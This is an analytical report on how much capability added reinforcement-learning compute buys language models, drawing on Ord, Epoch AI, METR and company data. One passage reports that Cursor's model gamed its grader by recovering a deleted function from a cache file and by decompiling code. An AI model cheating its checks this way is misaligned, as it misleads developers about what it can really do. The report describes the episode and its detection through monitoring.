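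3. **Falling costs.** Epoch AI expects a new ability to become cheap within a few years. Its cheap version may be less reliable outside benchmarks.
4. **Pretraining.** Ord's case assumes that it has stalled. The AI Futures Project doubts that further progress depends on it.
5. **Compute for experiments.** Davidson thinks AI researchers may be able to speed up progress a great deal on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics expect them to run out of experiments.
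6. **The reach of longer thinking.** Both views need it to lift a model well above its ordinary level. Otherwise there is no expensive human-level system to study, and nothing new to distil.
7. **Who uses the expensive model first.** If developers sell it, outsiders can examine it while it is scarce. If they keep it for research, outsiders can examine it only by invitation, and it may soon have helped to build its successor.

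## How much capability more reinforcement learning compute buys

Ord gives a low estimate of how much capability more RL compute adds. He uses an argument about information to suggest why RL might be inefficient, and slopes read from OpenAI's charts to estimate that matching the gain from thinking 100 times longer takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

### How much a model can learn from each token

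In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information a model can gain per token in pretraining and in RL. During pretraining, the model guesses each next token and then sees the right one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The model gains less because it soon learns which tokens are common and which fit the context. Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, GPT-4 has around 10^12 parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10^13 bits, and it was trained on around 10^13 tokens, so it had room to store about 3 bits per token.

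In RL on a task with a right answer, the model writes a whole attempt, or episode, and then learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula averages the surprise of a success, −log₂ p, and the surprise of a failure, −log₂(1 − p), weighted by how often each happens. The average peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5, where the result is hardest to predict. When p is 0.1, a success gives 3.3 bits but happens so rarely that the average falls to 0.47. At 0.01 the average is 0.08. The formula is symmetrical, so success rates of 90% and 99% give the same low values. The last gains in reliability therefore take many episodes, since a model that already succeeds 99% of the time needs about twelve to gain one bit.

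Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for models of o1's generation. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem when it came out and 23,000 after an update in May 2025. For the long software tasks that METR sets, Ord guesses a million. At a 50% success rate, the ratio of information per token in pretraining to information per token in RL is

3 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 30,000 for the shorter episodes

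3 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 3,000,000 for the longer ones

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord accepts that what it does learn may be quite different. The model may not absorb everything pretraining offers. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since a programmer cares more about whether a program works than about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. A grader can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

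Developers have since found richer signals than partial credit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 announcement from a company that makes AI coding tools, describes attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one final reward gave little sign of which step had gone wrong. If the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint changed the model's next-token probabilities, and Cursor then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gave the model information about every token in the faulty step, instead of a fraction of a bit for the whole attempt. Cursor also made harder tasks during training once the model was getting most of the old ones right, in line with the formula.

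If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, the graph of scores against the logarithm of compute would move to the right but keep its slope. The graph flattens if the information per FLOP keeps falling during training, for instance because episodes get longer. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows 10 times the steps. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, their slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with episodes of fixed length. A developer could avoid this by keeping episodes short, but then the model would get no practice at long tasks.

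RL has produced large gains even though it gives models very few bits of information to learn from. Ord guesses that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go programs, for example, were superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects without anyone choosing them, so a model that improved on one test had usually improved at many other things. Ord expects RL to bring fewer of these unplanned abilities.

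In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used RL to train 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems. The models improved on other maths tests, from school exercises up to the AIME, but hardly at all on coding and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Because the training covered only maths, we can infer little from this about models trained on many kinds of work. The result does suggest that a developer would have to pay for training on each kind.

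### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

The o1 charts have no absolute numbers on the compute axis, but OpenAI put relative ones on a 2025 version. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 revision of the earlier essay, uses that version to confirm that both charts span about a hundredfold increase in compute. Across that span, more thinking raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, and more RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so an equal gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute, four instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100.

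Percentages can mislead here, because a score cannot pass 100% and the last few points are usually the hardest. Odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed, avoid this. With 100 times more compute for thinking, the score rises from 20% to 80%, which takes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase. With 100 times more compute for RL, it rises from one third to two thirds, which takes the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, a 4-fold increase. RL therefore needs two successive 100-fold increases in compute to match one for thinking (4 × 4 = 16), and the slope in log odds is again twice as steep for thinking as for RL.

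OpenAI showed a longer curve at the launch of o3. Over three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3, the score on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%.

| | Score | Compute multiplied by | Odds multiplied by | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more thinking | 20% to 80% | 100 | 16 | 100 times |
| o1, more RL | 33% to 66% | 100 | 4 | 10,000 times |
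| o1 and o3, more RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 | 21 | about 4,500 times |

The longer curve gives a little under half of Ord's figure, which is good agreement for scores read off a graph.

Ord also compares how many tokens each model needs. With about ten times as much RL as o1, o3 reaches the same score with a third of the tokens, as the slopes predict. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3 on tests of coding and science. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, all three models share the pretrained base of GPT-4o, so better pretraining would not explain the savings. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it gave GPT-5. Ord assumes another tenfold increase because that would fit the pattern, so the comparison cannot test the pattern. OpenAI presumably improved its training methods between models too. If so, those improvements account for part of the savings, and the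 extra compute contributed even less than the slopes imply.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to improve on a task that a model can solve at all. It adds that he mostly leaves out other uses of inference compute, such as making many attempts and keeping the best, and that including them would make inference look even better. It also agrees that RL opens up new tasks, including many of METR's, largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. Earlier models could not do those tasks however long they thought, so an exchange rate between RL and thinking doesn't measure this gain.

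### A million-fold increase for one more GPT

To judge how far RL could replace pretraining, Ord estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it would take six, or a million times more RL compute.

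This estimate, which Ord calls an educated guess, is much weaker than the 10,000-fold one. OpenAI's published RL curves cover four tenfold steps, so the estimate assumes the line stays straight for two more. The calculation also multiplies two uncertain exchange rates in the exponent, so small errors in either can change the result greatly. If the slope from the o3 curve is right, the estimate falls from a million to about 300,000. If 100 times more training is also worth only 300 times more inference, rather than 1,000, it falls to about 33,000. A new GPT generation was also better at almost everything, which a competition maths score cannot measure.

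If the million-fold figure is right, RL alone cannot produce another such jump. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Scaling that up a million-fold would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and the training would use five years of the world's electricity.

Ord also estimates that by late 2025 developers had raised RL compute about a million-fold from a tiny starting level, while at most doubling the total cost of training. On these figures, RL had by then very cheaply delivered a capability gain about as large as that between successive GPT generations, but Ord doubts that anyone can afford a second gain of that size.

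### When more RL stops being cheap

RL was a bargain because it started so small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and the developer keeps increasing RL tenfold:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.09 |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,100 to 10,100 | 9.2 |

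Ord estimates that the increase in each row improves the model about as much as letting it think three times longer. A company with many customers would readily spend 9% more on training to avoid tripling the cost of every answer. Multiplying the training bill by 5.5 is a harder decision, and after that each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the bill almost tenfold.

In the October version, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase before cheap growth ended. The November paper allows for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times.

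Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast in May 2025 that RL compute would soon stop growing so quickly. It put the RL for DeepSeek's R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, costing around $1 million, when the largest training runs already exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If RL at the leading companies started near R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about twenty months instead of three to five. If Ord's slope also held, each tenfold increase would still bring the equivalent of three times as much thinking.

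The starting point of this forecast is uncertain. By Epoch AI's estimate, R1's RL cost about 20% as much as pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. But at tenfold growth every four months, even a fivefold error in the starting point moves the forecast date by less than three months.

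xAI seems to have reached the crossover early. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The other leading developers, which Ord thought were close behind, rarely publish such figures.

The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from Cursor, which builds its coding models on bases that others have pretrained. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor gave Composer 1.5, released in February, 20 times as much RL as the previous version on the same base, and that this later training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and Handy AI's *Model Drop* both put Cursor's own training at 85% of total compute, which would be nearly six times the base model's share. That 85% includes some additional pretraining, so the figure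 for RL alone is lower. Unlike OpenAI or Google, Cursor also had a free base model to start from. Still, a company with limited money kept buying more training well after it stopped being cheap, and then announced a larger model with ten times the total compute.

The 5.5-fold increase applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI finds that final runs take a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes mainly to experiments and other development work. If the share were a tenth, a final run 5.5 times larger would raise total research compute by 45%. The true increase would probably be greater, because developers usually want to run larger experiments before a larger final run.

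### RL curves from controlled experiments

OpenAI's curves come from products, where many things change at once. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours varying one part of the training method at a time. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

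R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R_0 is the share before that training. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

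The ratio of the gain the model has made to the gain still to come is (C ÷ C_mid)^B, where C is the RL compute used and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. In one comparison, B was 2.01 for the best method, which Khatri and colleagues named ScaleRL. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. At ten times C_mid, the model has made 99% of its possible gain, so further compute adds almost nothing if the model and problems stay fixed. Ord likewise interprets OpenAI's straight lines as the middle part of longer S-curves.

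The curves predicted later results well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched its scores up to 100,000 hours. A fit to the first 16,000 hours for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, stayed accurate up to 45,000 hours. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a ScaleRL run three times, the ceilings differed by only about 0.02.

Several changes raised the ceiling. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Rush, at Cursor, also reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better RL results. So the return on RL compute depends partly on what the developer has already spent on the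 base model.

Tan and colleagues fitted a different formula to models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family:

log L = −k log C + E

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and k and E depend on the model's size. In the formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same fraction, so accuracy can keep rising toward 100%. Curves fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the formula also fit models from the Llama 3 family. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

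Both formulas fit their own data closely, but their predictions differ for much more compute. The S-curve predicts that gains will nearly stop, while the other formula predicts that errors will keep shrinking indefinitely. Tan and colleagues' largest model solved about 59% of the held-out problems, which leaves a lot of room above their results for a ceiling they had not reached.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures progress in Elo ratings, which avoid the limits of a percentage score. The researchers trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They ran pairs of trained networks on the same game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated the ratings from the wins. The best rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold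 increase in compute. A 241-point lead means winning about four levels in five. Fits to small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. Average game scores were much less predictable, so how smooth RL progress looks depends partly on the measure.

Zheng and colleagues' largest run used 10^19 FLOP, about 1/60,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL training, and their networks were not language models. Even within Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law. The study does add an example of RL giving steady gains with each of several tenfold increases in compute, on games that generate new levels and so never run out of practice material.

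### How to spend the compute

The same amount of RL compute can buy different gains depending on how a developer divides it up. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute in attempts:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

One study used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a small budget, few attempts per problem and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easier problems, which the model could already solve 30–60% of the time, 512 attempts still worked better than larger numbers, in a test that went up to 2,048.

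Extra attempts help in different ways on hard and easy problems. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 tries, a batch of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the model has nothing to learn from. With 512 attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time. On easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more consistent. In both cases, the benefit ran out with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, much as it did for Khatri and colleagues.

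To keep scaling up reinforcement learning, a developer needs new problems. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable ones might be hard to find or generate. Reusing problems helps a little. Tan and colleagues could use each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, but 100 repetitions made the model do worse on new problems. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. For one type of task, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to restore it and was graded using the program's own tests.

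The model sometimes passed by cheating. It once recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled existing code to reconstruct what it was supposed to write. When this happens, the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, and more compute teaches the model to cheat better. Cursor caught these examples with monitoring tools, but doing more RL requires checking the tasks as well as adding compute.

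### Slopes that change with the algorithm

Epoch AI mainly criticises the 10,000-fold estimate for treating OpenAI's early slopes as a lasting property of RL. The charts have few points, the axes give no absolute amounts, and outsiders do not know the training details. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI thinks better methods and more varied tasks have probably made the slope steeper since then. Developers have also put much of their effort into teaching models new kinds of work, which a maths test would not measure.

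Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain. If the same improvement applied to OpenAI's curves, the 10,000-fold estimate would fall to 100-fold and the million-fold estimate to 1,000-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, the latter change would shorten the time needed from ten years to five.

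Epoch AI accepts that the ScaleRL runs were far smaller than o1's or o3's, so we can't assume the same improvement at their scale. Many of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested also made the curve steeper without raising the ceiling much, which means a model reaches a similar ceiling sooner. The five-year figure assumes that the developer also keeps raising the ceiling, through better base models, longer episodes or new tasks. A developer that did this could do much better than Ord expects, but part of the gain would come from things other than RL compute.

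## Where the reasoning models' gains came from and whether the speed-up will last

The slopes suggest how much another tenfold increase in RL compute might improve performance, but they don't show what produced the gains since 2024. How long the fast pace can last depends on the source of those gains, and so does the cost of each task, which rises if the gains came from longer answers rather than better training.

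### Better training or longer answers

Ord tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer thinking in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users call Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had built 3.7 from 3.6. When he plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, they formed a straight line, and Sonnet 3.6 scored slightly below it. Ord credits that gap to training, because it is measured at the same answer length, and credits the rest of the rise, up to 3.7's longest answers, to longer thinking.

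| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the older model's, so an answer could cost 30 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning was more than 10 times as long.

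Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already studied the same pair of models and credited about half the gain to training and half to longer output. They estimated the benefit of training by switching off 3.7's thinking. But the model still wrote about twice as much as 3.6 did, as they acknowledged, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length. Ord's comparison avoids this problem.

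Any such split still depends on whether training or length is added first. Suppose that Sonnet 3.6 would have gained only 4 points on MATH level 5 from writing 30 times as much, because it hadn't been trained to use the extra space. Someone who added length first would then credit 4 points to length and 30 to training. Ord adds training first and credits 6 points to training and 28 to length. In this made-up case, 24 of the 34 points appear only when the model has both. Ord's table therefore doesn't show that RL contributed little, since the model learned to use 30 times as many tokens through RL. But Ord's order is the useful one for questions about cost, because a user who won't pay for the extra tokens loses 28 of the 34 points.

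The evidence also comes from a single pair of models. Ord would like to compare successive reasoning models to see whether ten times more RL improves answers at every length or mostly lets the model write for longer. This is hard for outsiders because a new public model usually has other improvements too, which would make the benefit of RL look bigger than it is.

### Gains without a better base model

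Figures from December 2026 help to rule out better pretraining as another source of the first reasoning models' gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL that comes afterwards. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, the difference probably comes from something after pretraining.

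Kaplan set loss beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
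| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored another 6.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a clearly lower loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining still raised scores. It scored 12 points lower than o3.

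Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over 3.5 although neither is a reasoning model, so some gains after pretraining don't need long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 then added 7.6 points. The identical losses also support Ord's assumption that 3.6 and 3.7 shared a base model, or at least had equally good ones.

Something similar happened in 2026, long after the first reasoning models. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6. A stall in pretraining would therefore not have stopped progress over those two months.

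These figures leave out how many tokens each model used per answer, so nobody can divide o1's 15.5 points between training and longer thinking, or work out what they added to the cost of a task. If the 7.6-point gain from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 split the same way as the gains on Ord's three benchmarks, training would account for between 0.6 and 2.8 points at equal answer length. That is only a rough guide, because AECI covers many other tests.

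METR researchers hypothesize that making good use of extra tokens is partly a separate skill from predicting text, and that the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). Progress in using tokens could raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves, as happened from GPT-4o to o3. The hypothesis might also explain why ECI did not rise faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall an estimated seven times faster (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). METR proposed the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

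### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, on a scale that Epoch AI sets by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

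Reasoning models could still explain the speed-up, even though the trend bends in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Epoch AI required the two lines it fitted to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper climb, that requirement would place the bend before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by allowing for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

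Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times faster than non-reasoning models. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so we can't tell from this test whether the new pace is steady or still rising.

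The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Each model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in RL. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change would have been hard to detect. But the result is consistent with the worry that RL brings fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. The three measures that showed a speed-up focus heavily on maths and programming, where answers can be checked automatically.

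The units deserve some suspicion too. Epoch AI built its maths index by assuming that the chance of a right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chose the values that best reproduced the models' results, then rescaled them to match ECI's scale. A gain from 150 to 160 on such a scale may not represent as much progress as a gain from 120 to 130, so comparisons of pace depend partly on how the scale was built.

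Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning trend line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. If reasoning models had brought only a one-time jump, that gap would have stayed the same. But extending the non-reasoning line to June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, gives a gap of about 18 points.

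### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses units that are easier to interpret. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was about 5 minutes in March 2023. Epoch AI's table of METR's results lists 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 91 for o3 in April 2025 and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. After revising its tasks in 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. A single model affects the estimate more when the period is shorter. The figures in Epoch AI's table imply a doubling every 3.9 months from o1 to Opus 4.5, but every 5.4 months if the endpoint is instead GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Opus 4.5. METR's confidence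 interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026).

### Was it a single step?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that the acceleration in time horizons might be temporary. The old pace would return once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute and can grow no faster than total compute. On this view, RL moves the long-term trend forward only once, by less than a year.

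The time horizons up to late 2025 fit this quite well. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's, they would have reached about 130 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's actual horizon was 289 minutes, about eight months ahead of that trend. ECI fits much worse, because an 18-point lead equals nearly three years of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models.

Nesov's argument also implies a slowdown soon after RL catches up. If RL caught up at xAI in 2025 and elsewhere by about 2026, the slowdown should have begun to show by now. The ECI record stayed close to its 14-point trend until June 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data released by mid-August beat Fable 5, and by then the trend line was two points above Fable 5's score. That shortfall is within the expected scatter, so it is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Anthropic's released models kept improving on AECI, from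 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September, a pace of more than 20 points a year.

Nesov could still be right about RL. Loss fell at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so better pretraining may have kept progress fast as the gains from scaling up RL shrank. A combined index would then show fast progress throughout, even if neither source could have sustained it alone.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist makes another version of the single-step argument by looking at companies separately. Nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, and its models then held the record for long enough that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Nostalgebraist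 suggests that if each company sped up only once, large-scale RL may just have reached Anthropic later.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models fit the pattern. Anthropic's models gained about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then about 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. These rates are crude because each is calculated from only two models, and the second period is only six and a half months long.

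But Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, about nine months before its pace changed. For nostalgebraist's explanation to work, Anthropic must have started large-scale RL well after its first reasoning model, which is plausible given how little RL the early models needed. The drop in Anthropic's loss, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 by April 2026, is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because OpenAI's first reasoning gains came with almost no change in loss. At least some of Anthropic's speed-up therefore probably came from better pretraining.

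*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the April model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a one-time jump, after which Anthropic would return to its previous pace, or the start of a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways to compare these possibilities. METR's trend line for the recent period rises by 29 points a year. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

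The later scores are evidence that the speed-up was more than a one-time jump. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, AECI rose by about 15 points a year, even including the first reasoning gains. The rise from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 was clearly faster, and it began after Mythos Preview.

### Help from AI itself

The rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, which METR tentatively favours, is that AI now does a large part of the work of improving AI. Coding agents became much more useful during 2025, which fits the timing of the speed-up.

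Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, as nostalgebraist points out. So if they caused Anthropic's later acceleration, OpenAI's must have had a different cause. Two similar accelerations could have different causes, but a single cause would be simpler. It is also odd that OpenAI, whose staff had strong coding agents too, shows no second acceleration of the same kind in ECI.

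The direct evidence is weaker than METR's headline estimate suggests. METR says that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that METR also thinks something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but the details are redacted.

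Davidson argues that if AI did not add much research labour, the speed-up must have come from the same research effort producing more progress than before, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. That would help future AI researchers, because each unit of their effort would produce more progress.

Progress can also come in bursts when earlier research reaches a product all at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes OpenAI's fall in loss in 2026 to such a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it accumulated compute it could not use. When a large run finally worked, the company could apply two years of ordinary human research and the spare compute within a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Such a backlog is an overhang, and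 the fast pace ends when the developer has used it up.

### Data that could settle it

The two main explanations make different predictions:

| Data | If RL was catching up | If AI help drives the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute at each company, month by month | Progress slows when RL can grow no faster than total compute | Progress stays fast after that point |
| When each company sped up | Soon after its own large increase in RL | Soon after its staff got strong research agents |
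| Research projects with and without the newest AI | Similar rates of progress | Much faster progress with AI |

The experiment in the third row would give the most direct answer. A developer could choose projects at random, withhold its newest model from half of them for a few weeks, and compare the results. Anthropic or OpenAI could do this today, though it would slow some of its own research. The first row would take less work, because the companies already know how much compute they spend on RL.

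Developers would also have to publish scores for the base model and each later version at several fixed numbers of tokens per answer to show how much of the gain came from longer thinking. The most useful comparison would be between two versions with the same pretraining but different amounts of RL. If the newer version did better even with short answers, customers would get that improvement without paying for extra tokens on every task.

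Without internal data, outsiders can only watch the pace of progress. If it returned to the old rate while research agents kept improving, that would be strong evidence against AI help as the main cause of the speed-up. A steady doubled rate would be less conclusive, since AI's help would have to keep growing even to sustain that rate.

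## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

If much of the progress since 2024 came from longer answers, the best models should be getting more expensive to run on each task. In December 2025, Ord looked for this rise in cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using METR's tests of AI agents, which are models that do a job in many steps, running programs and reading the results.

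Ord measures "hourly" cost, which is the cost of having an agent do a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need. If an agent does a job for $20 that would take a skilled person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes. A rising hourly cost means agents are becoming less competitive with people.

METR gives each model more tokens until its performance levels off, and sometimes goes far past that point, so its total spending is a poor guide to how much was needed to reach that performance. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches as the budget per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so each fixed hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. A model's hourly cost is lowest where its curve just touches the line for the lowest hourly cost it reaches. Beyond that point, cost rises proportionally faster than the time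 horizon.

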